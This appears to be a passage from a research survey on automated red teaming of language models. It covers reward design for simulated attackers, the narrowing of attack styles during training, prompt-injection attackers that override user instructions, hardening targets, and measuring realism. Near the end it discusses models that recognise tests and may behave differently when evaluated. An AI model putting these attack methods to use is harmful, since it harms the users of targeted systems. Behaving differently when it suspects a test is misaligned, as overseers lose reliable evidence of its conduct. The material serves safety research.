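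The judge was Qwen3.5-9B, given a few examples. With the best set of examples, it picked the real conversation from a pair only 71% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A judge with that error rate can still be useful for comparing simulators that have never trained against it, but in reinforcement learning the simulator tries many kinds of message and repeats the ones the judge wrongly prefers.

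Gul and colleagues conclude that language models are not effective judges of naturalness. That is too general, because a stronger judge has worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and showed it the user's earlier messages, the user's real reply and a simulated reply. The judge gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is), and the reward was

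(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4, which means the judge can't tell, gives a reward of 0.5, and the reward is capped at 0.67. The cap removes any benefit from seeming much more human than the actual person, a form of cheating that had appeared in preliminary experiments. Wang and colleagues also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real one, which would have ruled out the 400-word messages.

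They then asked people to pick the real reply from each pair. In chatbot conversations, people chose the simulated reply 57% of the time, compared with 49% before this training. For Reddit comments, the share rose from 41% to 50%. A perfect imitation should score 50%, so the Reddit result is the more straightforward improvement. At 57%, people found the simulated chatbot messages slightly more convincing than the real ones, which is not clearly better than 49%.

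The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one kind of judge failed and the other worked. Wang and colleagues used a larger judge, a cap, a length limit and a record of each user's earlier behaviour. Their simulator also wrote only one reply in a real conversation, while UserLM-2.0 wrote every user message, so its errors could build up.

None of this is evidence about malicious users, because UserLM-2.0's data came from the non-toxic part of WildChat and Gul and colleagues filtered out further conversations that contained toxic text. They also removed conversations in which users had tried to get round the chatbot's restrictions by pasting an invented dialogue into the first message. To apply the method to attackers, a tester would need real malicious conversations for the discriminator. If all the discriminator's real examples came from ordinary users, it could learn to treat harmful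 requests as a sign of simulation, and the naturalness reward would then push the simulator towards harmless requests.

### Likely text and human text

UserLM-2.0's reward says nothing about whether the assistant fails. A tester can also start from the other side, by rewarding an attacker for success and using realism to limit how it succeeds. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, did this with likelihood as the measure of realism. Their attacker continues an ordinary Reddit conversation, and the target, a base model, continues from there. If s is the text so far, a the attacker's addition and s′ the target's continuation, the reward is

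α × unsafe(s′) + ζ × unsafe(a, s′) + γ × log p_target(a | s) / length(a).

The first two terms are scores from Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text. The first scores the target's words alone, and the second scores both models' words together. The last term is the average log probability per token that the target assigns to the attacker's words. This is the negative of log perplexity, so a larger γ favours attacks with lower perplexity under the target. At each step, the attacker wrote two candidates and was trained to favour the one that led to the higher reward.

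With γ at 0.25, the target's continuation was unsafe 39.0% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative. When Hardy and colleagues varied γ, they found that a stronger push for success made the attacker's text less probable. Probable attacks are useful to a developer because a filter that blocks strange text won't stop them, and because a model might produce such text without anyone attacking it.

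But text can be probable without resembling human writing. In the UserLM-8b experiments, low perplexity was a sign of realism because it meant the simulator had predicted real users' messages well. Here the target model is predicting the attacker's messages, and a language model tends to assign the highest probability to its own text.

| Who wrote the attack | Log perplexity for the target | Contribution to the reward at γ = 0.25 |
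|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 3.07 | −0.77 |
| The trained attacker | 3.67 | −0.92 |
| People trying to provoke a chatbot | 4.28 | −1.07 |

If all three were equally successful, the reward would be highest for the untrained model's text and lowest for the human text. The comparison is rough because the human messages came from a different collection, not from Reddit. Still, misspellings and other human quirks make text less predictable. A discriminator does not have this bias because it can learn to recognize text that is too predictable to be human.

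### Difficult users who keep their goal

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, constrain the search with a list of requirements instead. Their system, StressSim, looks for users who make AI agents fail at tasks such as booking a table or returning a purchase. One model tracks which of the user's goals remain, a second plans the next move and a third writes the message. No weights change. For each task, a language model repeatedly rewrites the planner's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, using 20 trial conversations in all. The score for a conversation is

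−(S₁ + … + Sₘ) / m − β(1 − C).

Each S is 1 if the agent completed that part of the task and 0 if it didn't. C is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. To be valid, a conversation must meet all of these conditions:

- The user supplies or confirms every necessary piece of information before the agent does.
- The user sounds like a plausible customer and doesn't contradict earlier statements.
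- The user doesn't deliberately block progress or repeat the same thing excessively.
- The user is still trying to reach the assigned goal.

If the agent completes one of three parts of a task and β is 5, as in the main experiments, the score is −0.33 for a valid conversation and −5.33 for an invalid one. The lowest possible score for a valid conversation (−1) is still higher than the highest possible score for an invalid one (−5), so the search can't improve its score by making the conversation invalid, even if the agent then completes less of the task.

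Any β above 1 ranks individual conversations in the same order, with valid ones ahead of invalid ones. Sharma and colleagues report that a β of 2 made the agent less reliable and produced fewer valid conversations than a β of 10. That difference may be due to chance, or to the model that rewrites the instructions, which receives the scores.

The main reliability measure, pass^4, estimates how often an agent would succeed four times in a row. The researchers collected five valid conversations per task and scored the task 1 if the agent succeeded in all five, 0.2 if it succeeded in four and 0 otherwise. These are the results for 50 retail tasks.

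| Agent | Success rate, standard user | Success rate, StressSim | pass^4, standard user | pass^4, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, pass^4 fell by 69% and the ordinary success rate fell by 35%. The 69% figure is the largest drop the paper highlights for this agent. The decline is real, but pass^4 magnifies it because a single extra failure can reduce a task's score from 1 to 0.2. On another set of tasks, a hand-written user who asks for unavailable services lowered reliability more than StressSim did for all three agents tested. That user also produced valid conversations less often with two of the agents, but with Gemini 3.8 Flash the difference was only 98% against 100%.

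Another language model judges validity. Two people checked 100 conversations with the same criteria, and the judge's agreement with them on overall validity was 0.68 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge therefore applies the criteria reasonably well, but this doesn't show that real customers behave like the simulated users it passes. In one successful attack, the user books a restaurant for Sunday and then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday", meaning a train that nobody has mentioned. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday, a mistake that a human assistant could easily have made.

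The most common tactic, holding information back until a particular point in the conversation, appeared in 48% of the optimised instructions for one benchmark and 34% for the other. Tactics carried over only partly between agents. Instructions optimised against GPT-5.4 nano reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 from 32.0% to 18.4% but had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Sharma and colleagues designed these users to be difficult, not malicious. Some of the constraints would carry over to red teaming. For example, requiring the user to keep the goal would rule out drift towards a harmless request. Others would exclude realistic attackers. Someone who says the permit is for a film and then, after a refusal, says it is for a museum would fail the consistency check. Checking each conversation separately also wouldn't stop an attacker model from producing the same plausible conversation every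 time, whereas a retrained discriminator could learn to recognise it.

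## How a trained attacker narrows to one style

An attacker trained only for success gets the same reward for repeating a trick as for using it the first time, so it can narrow to one style. An early example was Perez and colleagues' attacker, which produced many questions about being invisible. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. How much this helps depends on the size of the penalty, and the effect can be calculated.

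### What the reward and the penalty lead to

Let p₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes message x, p(x) the probability that the trained attacker writes it, and r(x) the reward, which here is the message's chance of success. Training tries to maximise

Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p₀(x)).

The first sum is the average success rate. The second, known as the KL divergence, is 0 for an unchanged attacker and grows as the attacker moves away from the starting model. The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

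*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best attacker. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, making one message more likely makes others less likely. At the maximum, no such shift can improve the total, so the quantity

r(x) − β (log(p(x) / p₀(x)) + 1)

must be the same for every message. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = p₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z,

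where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose a realistic user model generates requests for the fake parking permit in three styles, and all messages within a style are equally likely to succeed. The starting shares and success rates are invented.

| Style | Starting share | Success rate | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.1 |
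|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Cover story | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Elaborate role-play | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

With β = 1, the attacker hardly changes, and its average success rate rises only from 17.5% to 19%. With β = 0.1, the success rate reaches 51%, but about three quarters of the attacks now use a style that one user in 20 chose.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty keeps every option's probability above zero, though a style can still become too rare to turn up in any test. The paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few patterns, is therefore true only in a strict sense. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a better description, in which maximising the average reward creates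 the pressure to collapse and the penalty only opposes it.

Testers often use very small penalties. Padmakumar and colleagues set the weight at 0.001, and two studies discussed below set it at 0.005. By the formula, at a weight of 0.005, an advantage of 10 percentage points in success would multiply a style's odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. In practice the effect is far smaller, because training ends after a limited number of updates and the algorithm rescales the rewards, but a penalty this small probably does little to preserve variety.

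An attacker that starts from a realistic user model may therefore lose its realistic mix of styles before its wording becomes unrealistic. In the example, training changes how often each style appears but not the messages within a style, so each message could still pass for human even though the messages as a whole no longer resemble what real users write. In practice, the wording would also change if tidier or longer messages succeeded more often.

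The change matters most to a tester who wants to know which failures users will cause. If the tester ran the untrained user model and kept the successful attacks, 40% would be blunt requests, 43% cover stories and 17% role-plays. If the tester used the attacker trained with β = 0.1 instead, about 1% of the successful attacks would be blunt requests.

The example probably exaggerates the narrowing in one respect. If each message always worked or always failed, and the attacker could tell which, it could keep the successful blunt requests and drop the rest. The same formula with β = 0.1 would then give the styles almost exactly the shares they have among the untrained model's successes (40%, 43% and 17%). How far an attacker narrows therefore depends partly on whether it learns which messages work or only which styles work.

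### Narrowing during training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs. The attacker, an assistant model called Qwen2.5-14B, was rewarded only for successful attacks. After every second attacker update, the target, Phi-4-mini, was trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

To measure variety, a separate model converted each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If d_b(u) is the average distance between attacks written for goal b after u updates, the share of the original diversity that remains is

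Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

with both sums taken over the same goals. After 24 updates, this measure had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the success rate of first attempts, measured against the untrained target, rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. The decline wasn't steady. In two runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its original level, so a tester who checked only the early updates would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

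A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal, and each attack's weight in training is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success has a weight of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If 12 succeed, the weights are +0.58 and −1.73. The calculation doesn't include whether an attack differs from the others.

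Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general. This was true at all 72 updates in the three original runs, so training was reinforcing a narrower set of attacks from the start. In new runs, attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. The advantage was about the same when the target never changed.

Late in the main run, 83–88% of attacks began with the same four words. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. That ten-point advantage was evidently enough for one pattern to displace most of the alternatives.

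Updating the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. After 12 updates to the attacker, it had kept 89% of its original diversity against a changing target and 50% against a fixed one. After 24, the figures were 55% and 52%. The length of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run of each kind, and the two runs already differed before the first target update. Halving the attacker's learning rate preserved 71% of the diversity, but that attacker was also less successful.

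Part of the decline in diversity reflects longer attacks. When adjusted for length, the three attackers' diversity was 57% to 84% of its original level. Counting broad strategies can also miss a loss of diversity. In one of the original runs, the attacks became more evenly spread across strategies, but those within each strategy became more alike.

### Four kinds of over-fitting

A model over-fits when it learns features of its training conditions that don't hold elsewhere. For an attacker, four kinds of over-fitting matter, and each needs a different test.

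| What the attacker over-fits to | Typical sign | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The most rewarding style | Most successes use one trick | Compare the variety of attacks, between and within strategies, with the starting model's |
| One target | It succeeds much less often against other models | Run the same attacks against unrelated targets |
| The judge's blind spots | A person would not count many of the successes | Rescore the successes with a different kind of judge, and read a sample |
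| One population and period | It predicts its training users well and other users poorly | Test it on real messages from other groups and later dates |

An attacker can settle into a narrow style and still succeed against new targets. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues report that their attackers settled on a few ways of framing requests. Yet one attacker, trained on multi-turn attacks against GPT-4.1, succeeded 82–93% of the time against three smaller models it hadn't trained against. A narrow style transfers well when it exploits a weakness that many models share, so good results on new targets don't show that an attacker is varied.

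Padmakumar and colleagues encountered over-fitting to the judge in early experiments, when they trained each attacker on a single goal and used a simple pattern-matching program as the judge. For the goal of producing malware, the program checked only whether the reply contained code, so some attacks earned the reward by asking for an unspecified script. For another goal, involving codes that control a computer terminal, a harmless request to highlight text counted as a success.

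After switching to many goals and a language-model judge with written criteria, the researchers did not see this kind of cheating in the samples they read. The pattern-matching programs also made the opposite mistake, missing code in some programming languages. A second judge is therefore useful only if it is likely to make different errors from the first, and two language models given the same criteria may make the same errors.

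Over-fitting to a population and period is the hardest kind to test for, because testing requires real malicious messages from outside the training data. With enough of these messages, a tester could measure the probability the attacker model assigns to them before and after it is trained with a reward for successful attacks. If the probability is low at the start, the original data were too narrow or too old. If it falls during training, the reward is moving the attacker away from real users. No study in this section included this test.

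### Attempts to keep attacks varied

After Perez and colleagues' work in 2022, researchers first tried rewarding novelty. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces its diversity penalty to curiosity-driven red teaming, a 2024 method by Hong and colleagues that rewards the attacker for producing new kinds of test. A trick then earns less each time the attacker repeats it, and eventually a less successful but newer trick earns more. The result depends on how the program measures similarity, because the attacker's tests need to be new only by that measure.

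Another approach is to train the attacker to use each style in proportion to its reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing an outcome's reward by its current probability. In the permit example, the shares would settle at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, because the reward divided by the share is then 1 for every style. If role-play grew to 0.8, its adjusted reward would fall to 0.75, and training would favour the other styles. This prevents collapse, but unless there is also a penalty for leaving the starting model, the shares don't reflect how often people use each style. Blunt requests would make up 10% of the attacks, although 70% of users make them.

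A third approach is to generate varied goals before training the attacker to reach them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combined this approach with a reward for attacks that differ in meaning. An attacker with many different goals can't send the same message every time, though it can still use the same role-play for every goal.

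Padmakumar and colleagues extended this idea by using a large language model to write the examples and disguises they gave their attacker, which they combined into 36,220 training prompts. The 15 training goals mostly concerned offensive language. The six goals they held back from training were technical, such as writing malware or recommending software packages that don't exist.

The best attacker gained much less on the new goals than on the familiar ones, which is not surprising because this was a demanding test of generalisation. The researchers had also chosen that attacker for its results on familiar goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals, compared with 29.35% for the chosen one. Longer training helped most on the familiar goals, while success on some of the new ones peaked earlier. An attacker can therefore also over-fit to its training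 goals, and choosing the version that scores best on them may make this worse.

Even with varied prompts, the trained attacker's successful attacks were on average slightly more alike than the untrained model's. The researchers then added a reward for being unlike a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one setting, this raised success on the new goals and made successful attacks more varied than the untrained model's, but slightly lowered success on the familiar goals. In the setting that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. All of these results come from single runs.

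A fixed set of reference attacks has the same weakness as the fixed discriminator in Gul and colleagues' early experiments, because the attacker can keep earning the reward by repeating one new style. The attacker in the successful run evidently did not do this.

Tan and colleagues instead compare each new successful attack with earlier successes, so the references change during training. Their penalty combines overlap in wording with similarity in meaning. They also train the target and the judge, alternating with the attacker, and add other models as targets. To see which parts mattered, they removed the diversity penalty, the training of the other two models, or both. In the table, a diversity of 0 means the attacks are nearly identical.

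| Target and judge also trained? | Diversity penalty? | Diversity | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker trained with neither remedy had the highest success rate against Nemotron, the weaker target, but almost never succeeded against Llama, the stronger one. The paper's text gives its success rate against Llama as 2.8%, but the table assigns that figure to the attacker trained with the penalty alone. A tester who looked only at Nemotron would have chosen the most over-fitted attacker. The remedies helped against Llama, but even the best attacker failed against it more than 93% of the time, so the claim that it achieves high success against both targets is wrong.

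Training the other two models increased diversity far more than the penalty did, but it isn't clear how long the benefit of training them lasts. Tan and colleagues measured diversity in the fourth round of training, and in Tava's experiment a changing target only postponed the narrowing. The diversity score also uses the same two kinds of similarity as the penalty, so some of the penalty's benefit may come from the attacker learning to raise the score.

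In a separate comparison, Tan and colleagues found that an attacker trained against several targets did better against all three test models than one trained against a single target. Training against several targets is the most direct remedy for over-fitting to one, although an attacker can still use one trick that works on all of them.

### Varied wording and varied attackers

Suppose an attacker requests a fake permit for a film, then one for a museum display, then one for a school play. The messages may share few words, but they all claim that the forgery won't be used as a real permit. A target that learns to recognise this excuse is protected against only one strategy, however many versions the attacker writes.

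*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this narrowing in two attackers trained to write prompt injections, even though both had safeguards against repetition. One was rewarded for attacks that differed in wording or embedding, and the other had an incentive to choose less predictable tokens. The attackers could satisfy both measures by rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text while still overriding the user's instructions in the same way.

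Bullwinkel and colleagues had similar trouble with chat attacks. An incentive for less predictable tokens increased diversity slightly but was difficult to tune. Another method kept token choice unpredictable but didn't change the attacker's dominant strategy. An attacker can phrase one trick in many ways, so unpredictable wording is a poor sign of varied attacks.

PIPETTE rewards new strategies instead. It breaks successful attacks into reusable components, each meant to represent a way of overriding the user, and gives an extra reward to attacks that the known components cannot explain. This is closer to what testers need than counting different words, if the components really correspond to strategies.

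Even a good measure of strategies doesn't restore the variety of real attackers. A trained attacker could invent many strategies that nobody uses and miss the few that fraudsters rely on. It could also use the right strategies in the wrong proportions, or never give up, never make a mistake and never return in a new conversation. The novelty rewards described here compare an attacker's messages with other machine-written attacks, so they discourage it from repeating itself but don't encourage it to behave like real attackers.

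Comparing the attacker with records of real misuse would directly test whether a diversity reward makes it more realistic. WildTeaming's list of 5,688 tactics from chat logs could be a starting point. A tester could calculate the share of those tactics that the attacker uses before and after the reward is added, then compare how often each tactic appears in the attacks and in the logs. If the attacks became more varied but matched no more of the real tactics, the reward would have increased variety but not realism. Even a good match would only show that the attacker resembles the people in those logs.

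### Hardening a target against one attacker

Developers often use successful attacks to train the target to resist them. If the attacker has narrowed to one style, the target may learn to block that style and remain vulnerable to others. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is unusually useful here because it reports tests of every version of the attacker against every version of the target.

The experiment started with two copies of the Llama 3 8B base model. One, the attacker, learned to write attacks from 16,000 examples. The other, the target, learned to follow instructions without extra safety training. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts and a safety classifier judged the target's replies. The attacker then learned to prefer prompts that had worked over those that had not, and the target learned to prefer safe replies over harmful ones. The table shows attack success rates.

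| Attacker | Original target | Target after 1 round | Target after 2 rounds | Target after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After 1 round | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After 3 rounds | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The target became much better at resisting old attackers. Its failure rate against the initial attacker fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. But when each target faced the attacker from the same round, the rate was 54.9%, then 59.0%, 51.5% and finally 74.0%. The last attacker had trained on attacks against the previous version of the target, not the final one.

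The final target looked very safe on a fixed set of test prompts, where its failure rate fell from 62.2% to 7.0%, below GPT-4's 15.5%. Diao and colleagues emphasise this result, which is correct, but it does not show that a newer attacker from the same series would succeed about three times out of four.

The final attacker may be stronger overall, but it improved most against hardened targets. Between the first and third rounds of training, the attacker's odds of success rose about 2.6-fold against the original target and 37-fold against the final one. Some of the gain could also come from exploiting the safety classifier, because the same classifier chose the training examples and measured success. All the attackers derive from one model, so the table doesn't show how well the target would resist an unrelated attacker.

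Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their hardened target against attacks from other sources. After training with their larger attacker, the target's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 23.7% to 1.7% on another set of harmful prompts. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, it fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The researchers suggest that the narrow range of attacks in training may explain the smaller improvement. A target hardened by a different method failed on only 10.3% of the same jailbreaks, so co-training with an attacker can protect better against them. However, the two methods differ in more than the variety of their attacks.

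These jailbreaks are the closest available test of whether hardening a target against a trained attacker also protects it against a style that people actually used. But they all come from one period, so a target could resist all of them and still give harmful help when someone asks in an unfamiliar way.

He et al. compared two attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by how well their injections trained a model to resist other attacks. During training, PISmith succeeded against Qwen3-4B 68.75% of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39%. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each attacker's successful injections and tested both copies with three new attacks. Under the strongest of these, the copy trained on PISmith's injections failed 47.5% of the time and the other copy 27.5%, even though PISmith had been about twice as successful as an attacker.

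He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition, since the target learns nothing new from extra successes with the same strategy. They compared only two attackers, which also differ in other ways, against one target. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the reverse with their own two attackers, where training with the larger one made the target safer on all four sets of attacks. A stronger attacker can therefore improve a defence, but its success rate alone doesn't predict whether it will.

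With PIPETTE's strategy reward and a new method for training the target, attacks that adapted to the target's responses succeeded 0–10% of the time on one benchmark. This is a strong result for prompt injection, but it reflects both changes. A similar experiment for chat would train one copy of a target to resist an attacker trained to succeed and another to resist a trained user simulator with malicious intents, then test both on recent attacks by people. This would show whether the simulator's more realistic mix of styles makes up for the failures it doesn't find.

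## Measuring whether a simulated user is realistic

In a safety test, simulated users who write like people are more likely to cause the failures that real users cause, and they give the target fewer cues that it is being tested. Testers can measure this realism in several ways, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Targets that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Either way, the test results become a poor guide to how the target will behave after release.

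*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the main purpose was to get a useful output or to evaluate the model. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

A model's accuracy here is the probability that it gives a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model was the most accurate.

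A model may recognise a test when asked about it but not consider the possibility otherwise. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues therefore treat such remarks as a lower bound on awareness and answers to direct questions as an upper bound. The upper bound depends on models answering honestly, which is untested.

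These results don't show how much simulated users help reveal that a transcript is a test, because many of the test transcripts are short benchmark questions. A better user simulator would not make those questions harder to recognize as tests.

The assistant's side of a transcript can also distort the comparison. When six models judged real coding conversations with six different assistants, all six judges rated those with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. This supports Gul and colleagues' decision to hide the assistant's replies from their discriminator.

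### What the wording reveals

Perplexity on held-out human text (real messages that were not in the training data) does not require a judge. But like the training loss, it does not evaluate conversations that the simulator produces.

A simulator can also write a lot of nonsense with little effect on its perplexity. Suppose we alter a simulator with a perplexity of 7.42 so that it writes nonsense half the time, choosing at random before each message. The probability it gives to any real message falls by at most half, which adds at most log 2, or 0.69, to the loss for that message. For a 20-token message, that is 0.035 per token, which raises perplexity to at most about 7.68.

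An AI-text detector such as Pangram examines the text a simulator writes, so it would catch nonsense more easily if the nonsense looked machine-written. But a simulator can avoid the assistant habits that Pangram looks for and still be unlike a real user, for example by losing track of its goal.

Training a discriminator on a particular set of simulators makes it much more accurate. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 4,146 conversations between paid participants and an AI assistant for clothes shopping, plus 3,549 conversations with simulated shoppers. Training raised the model's accuracy from 57% to 99%, and the trained model gave the simulated conversations an average probability of only 0.004 of being human.

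That score is less damning than it sounds, because a much simpler classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time, so vocabulary alone was enough to identify most of the simulated conversations. A discriminator can show that simulated users differ from real ones, but the difference may not affect how an assistant responds.

The near-zero scores also make it impossible to rank the simulators, so Meshi and colleagues trained separate discriminators on a prompted simulator and a fine-tuned one, then swapped them. The discriminator trained on the prompted simulator classified about 96% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as human. The discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator correctly classified about 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations as simulated. The fine-tuned simulator evidently lacked the prompted one's most obvious flaws,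 although its own discriminator still identified it every time. The swap also shows that a simulator's high score means little if the discriminator was not trained on that kind of simulator.

### What human and model judges can tell

The most direct test is to ask people whether a simulated user seems real, but outsiders are poor at judging some of what matters. In Meshi and colleagues' study, participants finished a conversation and shortly afterwards rated how satisfied and frustrated they had felt at each point in it. Other people and a language model then read the conversations and guessed those feelings.

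The table gives the agreement between each pair as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Outside readers and the participants themselves | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Language model and the participants themselves | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Language model and outside readers | 0.579 | 0.485 |

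The model and the outside readers agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the participants. Researchers often validate a model judge by showing that it agrees with human raters, but here both were wrong in much the same way. Malicious users who hide their purpose would probably be even harder to interpret.

Outside readers are better placed to judge whether a message is plausible, since that depends on the text and not on someone's private feelings. But if they read one conversation at a time, they can easily miss a pattern across many. For example, they might reasonably believe in a simulated user who thanks the chatbot for every answer, without noticing that a thousand simulated users all do the same, which is unrealistic.

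A model judge can instead compare transcripts in pairs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use the realism win rate. The judge sees one transcript from a test and one from real use and picks the one that seems more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the test, so 50% means it cannot tell them apart. The researchers preferred this to rating transcripts singly, partly because the judge sometimes rated real coding sessions as almost certainly tests.

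The choice of judge strongly affects how much the order of the transcripts changes the result. Menon and Aranguri (2026), in *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, compared ten simulated transcripts with ten real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as judge, favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the simulated transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5 as judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

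Showing each pair in both orders cancels the advantage of being shown second, but the judge is still biased. A judge that always picked the second transcript would then produce a win rate of exactly 50%, even if the simulated transcripts were absurd.

Menon and Aranguri also had the same judges score each transcript separately from 0 to 10. No simulated transcript had a higher average score than any real one, which implies a win rate of 0%. When the judges compared transcripts in pairs, even with the order balanced, Sonnet 4.5 gave win rates of 28% to 45% and Opus 4.5 gave 4.4% to 7%. The win rate is therefore more useful for comparing two simulators under the same conditions than for measuring how realistic either one is.

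### Comparing whole sets of conversations

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones about the same tasks, to find patterns that can't be seen in a single conversation. The real conversations came from two large public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and covered 16 subjects, including health, job applications, cybersecurity and songwriting. In each conversation, the user spent at least four messages on one task.

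A language model summarised the task in each real conversation, and seven simulated users then attempted it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. One simulated user was UserLM-8b, and the other six came from prompting three assistant models with two kinds of persona each. The generic persona was a human user, and the tailored one suited the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes for a conversation about managing the disease.

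The researchers compared eight features of the users' messages:

- what the user is asking for at each point, such as a fact or a piece of writing
- feedback on the chatbot's answers
- emotion
- personal details, such as age, illnesses or family
- what the user seems to know
- length
- readability and vocabulary
- grammatical errors

For features with fixed categories, such as feedback, the measure of difference is the total variation distance,

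½ × Σ |p − q|,

where p and q are the shares of a category among real and simulated users. Suppose that 80% of real messages contain no feedback, 15% complain and 5% give praise, while the simulated shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. The distance is half of 30 + 10 + 40, or 40 points. In other words, 40% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones.

The largest of these differences were in personal details and feedback.

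| User | Words per conversation | Error rate | Difference in feedback | Difference in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 9.17 | – | – |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tailored persona | 524 | 2.95 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, tailored persona | 2,102 | 6.52 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
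| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 2.00 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, tailored persona | 412 | 1.98 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The prompted users wrote too much, praised the chatbot too often and revealed too much about themselves. Tailored personas made them reveal even more, presumably because a model told that it has a certain illness or job tends to mention it. With a tailored persona, GPT-5.2 wrote 14 times as many words as real users. Personas are a common way to make prompted attackers more realistic, so it is worth checking how they change the messages.

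Liu and colleagues also say that simulated users tend to make fewer grammatical errors than real users, but UserLM-8b and GPT-5.2 with a generic persona had slightly higher error rates.

UserLM-8b was the closest to real users on most measures, though the researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours it because it was trained on WildChat. They also followed its developers' advice to reject messages of more than 25 words, which partly explains why its messages were short. Its vocabulary was much too narrow, scoring 21.4 on a measure of variety, compared with 59.0 for real users and over 112 for the prompted users. A detector that looks only for signs of an AI assistant could miss this narrow vocabulary.

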